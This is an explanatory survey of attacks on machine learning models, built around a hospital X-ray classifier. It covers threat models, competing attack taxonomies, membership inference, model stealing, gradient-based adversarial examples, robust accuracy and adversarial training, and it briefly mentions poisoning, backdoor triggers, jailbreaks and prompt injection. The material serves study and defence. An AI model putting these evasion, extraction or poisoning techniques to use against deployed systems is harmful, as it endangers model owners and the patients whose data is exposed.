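# Integrity and Confidentiality Attacks on Deep Learning, and Why Many Studies Cover Only Integrity

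## What an attacker can want from a trained model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data. An integrity attack makes a model produce outputs that the attacker wants or that the model's owner does not intend. A confidentiality attack reveals a model's training data or the model itself. Both kinds of attack work against deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

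Not every study covers both integrity and confidentiality attacks. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) concentrate on integrity and largely leave out confidentiality, because they consider integrity the most relevant threat in the computer-vision applications they focus on. Whether this restriction is reasonable depends on how much the two kinds of attack differ, and the difference starts with how a model is created.

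### Training and deployment

Suppose a hospital wants software to read chest X-rays. It needs a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, which here are pneumonia, tuberculosis and no finding. Rules for telling these apart in an image are hard to write by hand, so the hospital gathers several thousand old X-rays, and its radiologists attach the correct diagnosis, called the label, to each one. A training algorithm then searches for rules that match images to their labels across the whole collection.

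Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write such a model as a function $h_\theta(x)$ in *SoK*, their survey of security and privacy in machine learning. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray. The parameters $\theta$ are also numbers, and they determine what the function computes. In a neural network, they are mostly the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, and a large network has many millions of parameters. Before training, the parameters are close to random, and so are the model's outputs.

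Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's output lies from the label. For $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ the algorithm tries to make the average loss small:

$$\hat{r}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_h(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $l_h(x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on a single example. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.60, the loss is about 0.51, and if it gives 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. The model's diagnosis is right in both cases, since the correct class has the highest probability. But the loss is lower in the second case, so training keeps raising the model's confidence on the training X-rays after it already gets them right, and one kind of attacker can use this extra confidence.

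A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them does not show that the model is any good. The developer therefore keeps back a test set that shares no examples with the training set, and measures the test accuracy, which is the share of the test set that the model labels correctly. If a model does much better on its training data than on the test set, it has overfitted, meaning it has learned details of particular X-rays along with the general signs of disease.

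Test accuracy is also only an average. Papernot and colleagues point out that it estimates how the model does on inputs that resemble the data, and that a model can score highly while being badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur. This hardly matters in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for those inputs.

Once the test accuracy is good enough, the hospital deploys the model. Its parameters now stay fixed, and it computes diagnoses for new X-rays. Suppose the hospital puts it on a server and lets other clinics send in images through a web interface for a small fee. For each image, the clinic gets a diagnosis and the probabilities behind it, called confidence values, such as 0.90 for pneumonia, 0.07 for tuberculosis and 0.03 for no finding. Early commercial services normally returned these values. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction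 APIs*, found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all did so. The parameters and the training X-rays never leave the hospital's machines.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security had terms for what can go wrong with a trained model long before anyone deployed a neural network. It has three goals, which United States law defines in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction, availability means timely and reliable access to it, and confidentiality means keeping to the authorised restrictions on who may see it, which expressly includes protecting personal privacy and proprietary information. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199*, a page on the federal standard of that name, lists the corresponding losses as unauthorised modification or destruction, disruption of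 access or use, and unauthorised disclosure.

The goals are easy to tell apart in the hospital's ordinary patient database. Changing a blood group in a record violates integrity, copying the records and taking them home violates confidentiality, and locking the staff out with malicious software violates availability.

These terms fit a trained model less closely, so researchers have stretched them somewhat. An attacker can make the classifier give a wrong diagnosis without modifying anything the hospital has stored, which is not quite what the legal definition of integrity describes. Berghoff and colleagues give one example for each goal in an AI system: an attack on confidentiality might uncover the training data of a medical prognosis system, an attack on integrity might make a system produce specific wrong outputs, and an attack on availability might make a spam filter block legitimate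 messages. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that researchers in the field tend to say "privacy" for what is called "confidentiality" in traditional security, even when the secret is the model and no person's data is at stake.

### What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

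A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A security claim makes sense only relative to a threat model. The hospital's classifier, for example, may be safe from a stranger on the internet but defenceless against the technician who maintains its server.

The training data, parameters, inputs and outputs are all worth attacking, and an attacker may be able to change each of them or only read it. Changing the training X-rays or their labels can influence what the model learns, while changing the parameters alters the model directly. Reading the training data or the parameters is already a breach of confidentiality, but if the attacker does it by breaking into the server, it is a conventional break-in that has little to do with machine learning. Inputs and outputs are different because the hospital has invited outsiders to supply the inputs and read the outputs. Much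 of what follows depends on how much outsiders can learn from the outputs.

Attacks also differ in when they take place. An attack during training, called poisoning, alters the training data or the updates to the model so that the model learns something its owner did not want. This requires access, which a hospital may well provide without noticing. Berghoff and colleagues list several places where somebody could have interfered beforehand, including data sets from outside sources and pre-trained networks that developers download and adapt to their own task. Attacks on the finished model leave its parameters unchanged. Papernot and colleagues describe the attacker as either making the model produce outputs the attacker has chosen or using it to collect information. A few attacks need both stages. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour during training and later sets it off with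 an input that contains a chosen trigger.

Vassilev and colleagues divide an attacker's possible powers into six: control over the training data, the model, the inputs at deployment, the labels, or the learning algorithm's source code, and query access, the ability to send inputs and read the outputs. Query access is the least demanding, and every clinic that pays the hospital's fee has it.

What an attacker knows about a model is separate from what the attacker wants, and is usually described as white-box or black-box access. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, especially its architecture and parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if users can download it in a form they can run themselves, and black-box if they can reach it only through a query interface. By that definition,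 the hospital's classifier is a black box. If the hospital built the same model into a phone app, a capable attacker might take the app apart and recover the parameters.

Papers define "white-box" differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has some information about the model or its original training data. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attackers with full knowledge, including the training data, and use "gray-box" for anything between that and almost no knowledge. Two papers can therefore both report a white-box attack but assume quite different attackers. Few real attackers will have full knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption because it tests a system and its defences against the worst case. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical because these need only the interface that the system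 offers to everybody.

### Four attackers at the hospital

The first attacker wants a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a dishonest clinic wants to bill an insurer for treating pneumonia in a healthy patient. It alters the patient's X-ray, perhaps too slightly for a radiologist to notice, and submits it in the hope that the classifier will label it "pneumonia". This is an integrity attack, and it succeeds only if the model misclassifies that image.

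A competitor of the hospital, by contrast, wants the service to be useless and does not care which patients get which diagnosis. It might slip enough mislabelled X-rays into the training data to make the answers generally unreliable, or send images constructed to take unusually long to process, so that everyone else has to wait. Both attacks target availability, although the first works by causing wrong answers.

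The third attacker wants to know whether a particular patient was in the training set. Suppose the hospital took all its training X-rays from its HIV clinic, and an insurer has an old X-ray of one of its customers. If the insurer can establish that this X-ray was in the training set, it learns that the customer was a patient of the clinic and so very probably has HIV, even if the X-ray shows healthy lungs. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the same danger for any model trained on the records of people with one disease. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that even when the data are not tied to a single disease, membership can reveal where a person received care.

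The fourth attacker is a clinic that wants its own copy of the classifier so that it can stop paying per image. *PRADA* (2018), a paper on defending models against this kind of theft, lists a private training set, knowledge of the field and computing power among the things that go into a commercial model. The clinic would benefit from these without paying for them.

The insurer and the clinic can both get what they want even if the classifier makes no mistakes. The insurer submits the old X-ray unaltered, and the model correctly answers "pneumonia". The insurer then looks at the confidence value. Training raised the model's confidence on the X-rays in the training set, so one of those might score 0.99 where a comparable unseen image would score 0.90. Both diagnoses would be correct, but the difference in confidence leaks information about which X-rays were in the training set. Shokri and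 colleagues built their attack on this tendency of models to behave differently on their training data, and they give overfitting as a common cause but not the only one. The leak is a particular concern for hospitals because they often train on few patients, and according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), small hospital cohorts often lead to models that memorise heavily.

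Researchers dispute how often the insurer would succeed. A confidence of 0.99 does not by itself prove that the model trained on an X-ray, since an easy X-ray will score that highly either way. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined the most influential attacks of this type and concluded that they are a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. The 2025 study of healthcare models tried the attack on a model trained on electronic health records. Members scored slightly higher than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model that does equally well on old and new patients gives the insurer much less evidence, but the attack may still work, since the review cites research in which some individual records remained exposed in models that had not overfitted.

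Correct diagnoses help the clinic that wants a copy of the hospital's model. Each X-ray it submits, paired with the diagnosis it gets back, makes a labelled example of the kind the hospital's radiologists once produced by hand. With enough of these, the clinic can train its own classifier. Because the clinic is trying to match the hospital's model, its copy would inherit that model's errors too, and the fewer errors there are, the better the copy. Tramèr and colleagues stole simpler models this way from the online services of Amazon and BigML, using their own accounts in the role of the victim. *PRADA* points out that a provider can secure a model against physical theft, such as by locking up the parameter file, and still leave it open to copying through the interface customers use to request predictions.

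The hospital could check every diagnosis the service gave these two attackers and find no errors. Its only record of either attack would be the query log. In the insurer's case, that record might be a single X-ray from a paying customer.

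## How the taxonomy separates the kinds of attack

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presented an early taxonomy of attacks on machine learning with only two kinds of security violation, integrity and availability. It had no category for the insurer looking for a patient or the clinic copying the classifier. Confidentiality became a third category in 2011. The meaning of "integrity" has also changed since 2006, so two papers on integrity attacks may be about different things.

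### Filters and their two kinds of error

Barreno and colleagues wrote about filters. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that monitors network traffic and labels each event as normal or an intrusion. A spam filter does much the same with e-mail.

A filter can let something harmful through, which is a false negative, or block something harmless, which is a false positive. In the 2006 taxonomy, an integrity attack causes false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable. For example, the filter might reject so many legitimate connections that its administrators switch it off.

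The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the attacker's influence and by how specific the aim is. A causative attack, which researchers now usually call poisoning, interferes with training. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished system or analyses it offline. In a targeted attack, the attacker cares about one or a few particular inputs, while in an indiscriminate attack any input from a broad class will do. For example, a spammer with one specific advertisement to deliver needs a targeted attack, but the attack is indiscriminate if the spammer has a hundred variants and would be happy for any of them to arrive.

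Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, kept the two categories but tied availability more closely to false positives. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, which are mostly things behind the filter, such as the computers on a network. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with the system's normal operation. A virus author violates integrity by getting a virus past the filter and taking control of a machine the filter protects. An unscrupulous merchant violates availability by getting a filter to block traffic to a competitor's web shop.

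Integrity and availability attacks can both work by poisoning the training data, and then they differ only in the error the attacker wants. In an example from the 2010 paper, a spammer plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" to people whose filter regularly retrains on new mail. The spammer first sends harmless mail with the same words in a different order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A simple filter that only counts words treats the two messages as the same, so once it has learned to accept the harmless one, it accepts the advertisement too. This is an integrity attack. For an availability attack, the spammer would instead send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block normal mail.

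These definitions need two classes, one of which is harmful. Barreno and colleagues restricted their analysis to that case and noted that extending it to more classes is not straightforward. The hospital's classifier, for example, chooses between pneumonia, tuberculosis and no finding, none of which is a harmful class that a filter should block. When the dishonest clinic tricks the model into finding pneumonia in a healthy patient, a doctor would call the error a false positive. In the 2010 taxonomy, false positives usually indicate an availability attack, but the clinic is trying to get one particular wrong answer, not to disrupt the service.

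### Privacy becomes a third category

Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an attacker who knows a filter's decision boundary, the border between the inputs it accepts and those it rejects, might be able to infer confidential facts about the training set. But they make this point in their discussion, and their taxonomy doesn't include it. In the taxonomy, an exploratory attacker gathers information as a step toward another goal, such as finding an intrusion that the filter will miss.

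Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy as a third kind of violation in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which shares its title with NIST's much later report. Three of the paper's five authors had worked on both earlier versions of the taxonomy. In a privacy violation, the attacker obtains information from the learning system that compromises the secrecy or privacy of its users. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their original taxonomy did not capture such violations, and discuss them in a separate section because they consider them qualitatively different from the other two kinds.

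The new category fitted the rest of the taxonomy fairly easily. An exploratory attacker can probe a published model to learn about its training data. A causative attacker who controls some of the training examples can try to make the system reveal information about the others. The attacker's goal is separate from the stage of the attack, so knowing that an attacker poisoned the data is not enough to identify the goal.

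Huang and colleagues did not yet treat copying a model as a goal of its own. They discuss reverse engineering classifiers under exploratory integrity attacks, because a spammer who has reconstructed the decision boundary can look for a message that falls just on the permitted side. They also report that the spammer often doesn't need to reconstruct the whole boundary. For a broad family of classifiers, their algorithms found messages that evaded the filter and were nearly as close as possible to what the spammer wanted to send. The clinic that wants to stop paying the hospital, by contrast, has no use for a misclassified X-ray and needs a working copy of the model.

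### Outputs of the attacker's choosing

In their 2016 survey, Papernot and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that induces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing. The definition no longer requires a false negative, so it applies to any number of classes and to models that do not classify at all. An attacker might make a car's vision system misread a traffic sign so that the car accelerates, or make a learning agent act unintelligently in its surroundings.

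Under this taxonomy, the dishonest clinic's attack is an integrity attack. So is an attack that makes a face recognition system accept an impostor, an example Papernot and colleagues also use. They call this error a false positive, while Barreno and colleagues would expect a false negative. The terms differ because "positive" means a match in face recognition and a threat in intrusion detection, but both errors let in someone who should have been kept out.

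The broader definition also covers attacks that don't change the model's top prediction. For example, an intrusion detection system may raise an alarm only when its confidence that an event is an intrusion exceeds 0.90. If an attacker lowers that confidence from 0.95 to 0.85, the top prediction is still "intrusion", but the system raises no alarm.

Papernot and colleagues add privacy to the three traditional goals and observe that the four form two pairs. Integrity and availability both concern the model's outputs. Confidentiality and privacy both concern what an attacker can find out about the model and its training data. For example, a company that trades on financial markets may want to keep its model confidential because it is valuable property, while a hospital has to protect the privacy of the patients in its training set.

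Integrity and availability attacks use many of the same methods. An attacker may poison a self-driving car's training data to make it behave erratically (availability) or to make it misread one kind of sign (integrity). An input that forces the car to stop immediately could even block a whole motorway, denying service to everyone behind it.

Papernot and colleagues also consider availability ill defined for a model in isolation. A trained model is a function, and whether a clinic can get a diagnosis from it on time depends on the server, the network and the number of other clinics in the queue. Availability therefore makes sense only for the whole system around the model, whereas one can assess the integrity of a single output.

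*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard for engineers and lawyers, still uses the traditional definitions, which define all three goals by authorisation. Integrity, for example, means that only authorised parties can modify the system. But seven of the catalogue's eleven kinds of deliberate attack involve no violation of access or authorisation in the traditional technological sense. In one, which closely resembles the dishonest clinic's attack, somebody adds noise to an X-ray and the model's prediction changes from normal to abnormal. The attacker submits the image as any legitimate user would and modifies nothing in the system, yet the catalogue lists this as an attack on integrity. In practice, then, Siva Kumar and colleagues also judge integrity by the output.

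They also separate integrity from availability differently. Indiscriminate poisoning, which aims for an effect like denial of service, would be an availability attack for Barreno and colleagues, but Siva Kumar and colleagues classify all poisoning as an integrity attack. One of their examples is a model that predicts how much of the anticoagulant warfarin a patient needs. Researchers made 8% of its training data malicious, and the recommended dose changed by about 75% for half the patients. This could be classified as an attack on integrity or on availability, depending on the taxonomy, so counts of "integrity papers" may not be comparable unless they use the same one.

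### NIST's four categories

NIST has also revised its definitions. In the earlier edition of its taxonomy, NIST (2024) defined an integrity attack as one that results in an incorrect prediction, and an availability attack as an indiscriminate attempt to break down the model's performance. Under these definitions, the two differ mainly in scale.

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce outputs that serve the attacker's objective. This is close to Papernot's definition but adds the owner's intention. They now define an availability attack as one that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system. The U.S. Code likewise describes the availability of information as timely and reliable access. They still count some data poisoning as an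 availability attack, presumably because a service whose answers nobody can trust is not reliably accessible, even if it responds at once.

The third category is privacy, which in this field includes theft of the model. Vassilev and colleagues divide it into data privacy attacks and model privacy attacks. In a data privacy attack, the attacker seeks information about the training data: a record's content, its presence in the training set, a sensitive attribute of a person, or a property of the data as a whole. In a model privacy attack, the attacker seeks information about the model, such as its parameters or architecture. The insurer at the hospital is attempting a data privacy attack, and the copying clinic is attempting a model privacy attack.

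For generative AI, the category also covers secrets that were never in the model's training set. For example, a company may connect a language model to its internal documents so that employees can ask questions about them. If an outsider gets the system to disclose one of those documents, Vassilev and colleagues count this as a privacy compromise.

The taxonomy has a fourth category for generative AI, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system, such as training the model to refuse requests for harmful material. A prompt that defeats such restrictions is called a jailbreak.

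NIST includes misuse in its taxonomy for two reasons. As models became more capable, developers added technical protections against harmful use, which gave attackers something new to defeat. The techniques for defeating these protections are also often the same across models and kinds of misuse, so a taxonomy can classify the techniques without listing everything developers want to prevent.

The 2024 edition called its fourth category "abuse" and defined it by what the attacker did with the system, such as promoting hate speech or scaling up cyberattacks. By that definition, someone who used an unrestricted model to write propaganda might have counted as an attacker. The 2025 definition applies only if there is a restriction to circumvent.

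A jailbreak could also count as an integrity attack, since it produces outputs that the attacker chooses and the owner does not intend. The difference seems to be who is harmed. In their account of integrity, Vassilev and colleagues stress that an attacker can turn users' and businesses' trust in generative systems against them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and receives what he or she asked for. If that is working instructions for a weapon, the output may be accurate, and the victims are other people. The categories also overlap, and NIST lists prompt injection under all four.

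### Losing accuracy and losing integrity

Papernot and colleagues note that most performance measures in machine learning, including accuracy, focus on integrity. This makes it easy to mistakenly define integrity attacks as attacks that lower accuracy. Some of them do, but the example of a spam filter shows why this cannot be the definition.

Suppose the filter receives 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones and sorts 980 of them correctly, for an accuracy of 98%. Its 20 errors are 10 spam messages it lets through and 10 legitimate messages it blocks. The table shows what happens to these numbers if each of four attacks succeeds on its own.

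| Situation | Spam let through | Legitimate mail blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 10 | 10 | 98.0% |
| One chosen spam message gets through | 11 | 10 | 97.9% |
| The filter blocks 250 more legitimate messages | 10 | 260 | 73.0% |
| 250 more spam messages get through | 260 | 10 | 73.0% |
| The attacker recovers the senders in the training data | 10 | 10 | 98.0% |

An attacker who gets one chosen message through has carried out an integrity attack under every definition from 2006 to 2025. Accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, from 980 correct answers in 1,000 to 979, but one message is enough if it persuades an accountant to transfer a large sum to the wrong bank account.

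The filter's owner would have little chance of noticing this. Even without an attacker, accuracy varies from one batch of mail to the next. If each message independently has a 98% chance of correct treatment, the standard deviation of the accuracy over 1,000 messages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{1000}} \approx 0.0044$$

or about 0.44 percentage points, more than four times the effect of the attack. And if the owner measures accuracy on a test set that does not contain the attacker's message, the attack leaves the measured accuracy exactly where it was.

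A defence based on accuracy has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues describe one for SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores messages by the words in them. It was designed to stop an availability attack, in which the attacker sends messages containing a very large number of words, perhaps an entire dictionary. After training on them, the filter associates all those words with spam and starts blocking ordinary mail. The defence trains the filter with and without each new message, compares the errors on a set of labelled messages, and discards any new message that makes the filter substantially worse. It rejected every dictionary message they tried. But a planted message that helps only one later spam message get through might add no errors on the labelled set, in which case the defence would not discard it.

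Blocking 250 more legitimate messages is an availability attack in the early sense. The filter now blocks 52% of legitimate mail, and most people would turn it off. The attacker may want this because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a user who has disabled the filter will see the spammer's advertisements.

Each of the 250 blocked messages is also a wrong output. Berghoff and colleagues observe in a footnote that prevalent attacks on availability result from a large-scale violation of the integrity of the system's output data. They acknowledge that this departs somewhat from the usual meaning of the two terms in information security, but they keep the field's usage because it is so widely adopted.

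This does not hold for every availability attack. If somebody floods the filter with messages that take unusually long to process, legitimate mail may arrive hours late, but the filter's accuracy would remain at 98%.

Accuracy also fails to distinguish between attacks that do cause many errors. The filter is right 73% of the time whether it lets through 250 more spam messages or blocks 250 more legitimate ones. Under the 2010 taxonomy, the extra spam would normally be an integrity violation and the blocked mail an availability violation. To tell them apart, the owner has to count the two kinds of error separately.

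A large fall in accuracy also does not show that there has been an attack. Spam changes over time, so a filter trained on last year's messages may do badly on this year's even if nobody has tampered with it. Siva Kumar and colleagues list such failures separately as unintended, along with errors caused by noisy or tilted images. An integrity attack requires an attacker who benefits from the wrong output, and accuracy does not measure whether there is one.

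An attacker who recovers the senders in the training data does not change any of the filter's decisions. The attacker may learn that the mailbox's owner corresponds with a divorce lawyer or a cancer clinic, but the filter still sorts 980 of the 1,000 messages correctly. Measuring this loss of confidentiality requires a different test, such as counting how many senders the attacker names correctly and how many incorrectly.

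## How integrity attacks work and are measured

An ordinary test set shows how often a model errs on inputs that nobody has tampered with. To measure an integrity attack, researchers have to carry it out themselves and count the errors it causes. They mostly study two kinds of integrity attack, evasion and poisoning. In evasion, the attacker gives a trained model an altered input, called an adversarial example.

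### Evasion as an optimisation problem

The dishonest clinic has an X-ray of healthy lungs, which the hospital's classifier correctly labels "no finding". It wants to change the image so slightly that a radiologist would notice nothing, but still get a different label. To do so, it can look for the small change that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

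$x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta$ lists the change to each pixel value. The condition under "max" means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss, and an evasion attack then changes only the input to raise it.

A common choice for small colour photographs is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each one may move by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. The bound stands in for the requirement that a person still sees the same thing in the picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, call robustness within such a bound a necessary but not sufficient condition. A model must withstand changes of up to 8/255 to count as robust, but it may still fail if somebody rotates the image or sticks something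 on the object in it.

The clinic can bill the insurer only for pneumonia, so the label "tuberculosis" would be no use to it. It therefore needs a targeted attack, which lowers the loss against the label "pneumonia". An untargeted attack raises the loss against the correct label and succeeds with any wrong label. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) that an attacker can switch between the two by changing the objective.

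### Finding the change

The clinic can't try every possible change. Even if it considered only 100 pixels and could only raise, lower or keep each one, there would be $3^{100}$ combinations, a number with 48 digits. But a clinic with white-box access can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The fast gradient sign method uses only the direction of each of these effects:

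$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The attacker raises or lowers each pixel value by $\varepsilon$, whichever would increase the loss. The attack takes one gradient computation.

A linear model shows why this works so well. It multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose it has 100 features, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a positive score means "no finding". A healthy patient's X-ray scores +2. The attacker moves every feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by only $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$, but together they lower it by 2.5, to −0.5, which flips the label. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, the probability of the correct label falls from 0.88 to 0.38, and the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.13 to 0.97.

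Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If a coin toss decided the direction of each move, most of the moves would cancel out, and the standard deviation of the change in score would be $0.025 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.25$. To flip the label, the score would have to fall by eight standard deviations. A model can therefore classify noisy images very accurately and still be easy to attack.

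The attack also gets easier as the number of features grows. With 10,000 weights of the same size and a score that is still +2, moving each feature by slightly more than 0.002 would be enough. Images often have many thousands of pixel values.

Zhang and colleagues report that one leading explanation of adversarial examples is that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly when the input has many dimensions. Some researchers argue that this explanation fails for larger changes to the input, and others think that networks rely on fine, high-frequency patterns that people hardly see. The fast gradient sign method came out of the linear explanation and is widely used, although the explanation is still disputed.

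Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to 2004 work on linear spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to find them. Szegedy's group showed that deep image classifiers were vulnerable and introduced the term "adversarial example". Their method took many optimisation steps to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needed only one step.

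One step is often not the best an attacker can do. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raised the loss at first may later lower it. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many smaller steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write each step as

$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta^{t-1}} L(h_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\big)\Big)$$

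The attacker starts with a small random change, computes the gradient for the altered image, and moves every pixel value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, $\text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$, then moves any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. In training, Bartoldson and colleagues use ten attack steps of 2/255 within a bound of 8/255. A pixel value that starts at its original level can reach the limit in four steps, so it has six left to move back if the gradient changes sign.

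The hospital keeps its parameters secret, so the clinic can't compute this gradient directly. But the clinic can estimate it by submitting slightly different versions of the X-ray and comparing the confidence values the server returns. If the server returned only the diagnosis, the clinic could still search for the point at which the diagnosis changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The clinic could also train a substitute model, attack that, and submit the result to the hospital, since an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another.

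Real attackers may not use these methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-website detector that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The sample contains only cases in which the detector was unsure, so it would miss any attack that had fooled the detector completely. Blurring a logo can easily change pixel values by more than 8/255, so a detector that resists every change within that bound might still not resist a blur.

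### Robust accuracy and targeted success

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs. Robust accuracy is the share that stays correct under attack. Ideally, an image would count as correct only if no permitted change could make the model err:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[h_\theta(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

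The term in the sum is 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly after every permitted change and 0 otherwise. Nobody can test every change, so researchers run particular attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured value, because a better attack might make the model misclassify some of those images.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, at the same $\varepsilon$, one defended model kept 51.31% accuracy against 50 steps of projected gradient descent but only 42.43% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless it is reported with the attack and the bound.

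A targeted attack needs its own measure, the targeted success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the label the attacker chose. Suppose the clinic alters 400 healthy X-rays that the model had labelled correctly, aiming for "pneumonia" each time. The model then labels 100 of them "pneumonia", 60 "tuberculosis" and 240 "no finding". The attack has caused an error in 40% of cases, but its targeted success rate is 25% because the "tuberculosis" labels don't count. Those 60 errors still matter to the hospital, even though the clinic can't bill for them.

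### Adversarial training

The main defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea, and Madry and colleagues developed it into a standard method. It combines the attacker's problem with the developer's:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

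The expression $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}$ stands for the average over labelled images. For each batch of training images, the developer first runs an attack to find changes to the images that raise the loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. As the model changes, old adversarial examples stop working, so the developer must generate new ones for every batch. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step attack makes a training step take nine times as much computation as normal.

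RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows how much this helps. It ranks models by their lowest recorded accuracy under attack. For most models that figure comes from AutoAttack, but *RobustBench*, the paper describing the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, especially where AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Madry and colleagues developed the 2018 model, and Bartoldson and colleagues developed the 2024 model.

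| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The undefended network correctly classifies almost 95% of ordinary photographs, but the attack makes it misclassify every one. The 2024 model resists the attack far better, though the attack still turns more than a fifth of its correct answers into errors.

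Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this reduction for 186 robust models. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, their clean accuracy was on average 12.01 percentage points below that of the best undefended model. Part of this gap may come from the best undefended model having a better architecture. For the 41 models that could be compared with an undefended network of exactly the same architecture, the average gap was 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average same-architecture gap was 13.96 points, though only ten models had an exact match.

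The 2024 model in the table is only 1.1 points below the undefended network. But it is much larger than that network, and its developers trained it on 300 million synthetic images, so the comparison makes the defence look better than it is.

Whether a defence is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on how common attacks are. The 2018 model would make fewer errors than the undefended network only if attackers altered more than about 15% of all inputs. For the 2024 model, the figure is about 1.5%. If all errors did equal harm, a hospital that expects one fraudulent X-ray in 10,000 would be better off without either defence. But an attacker picks the errors that benefit them most, so one successful attack may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

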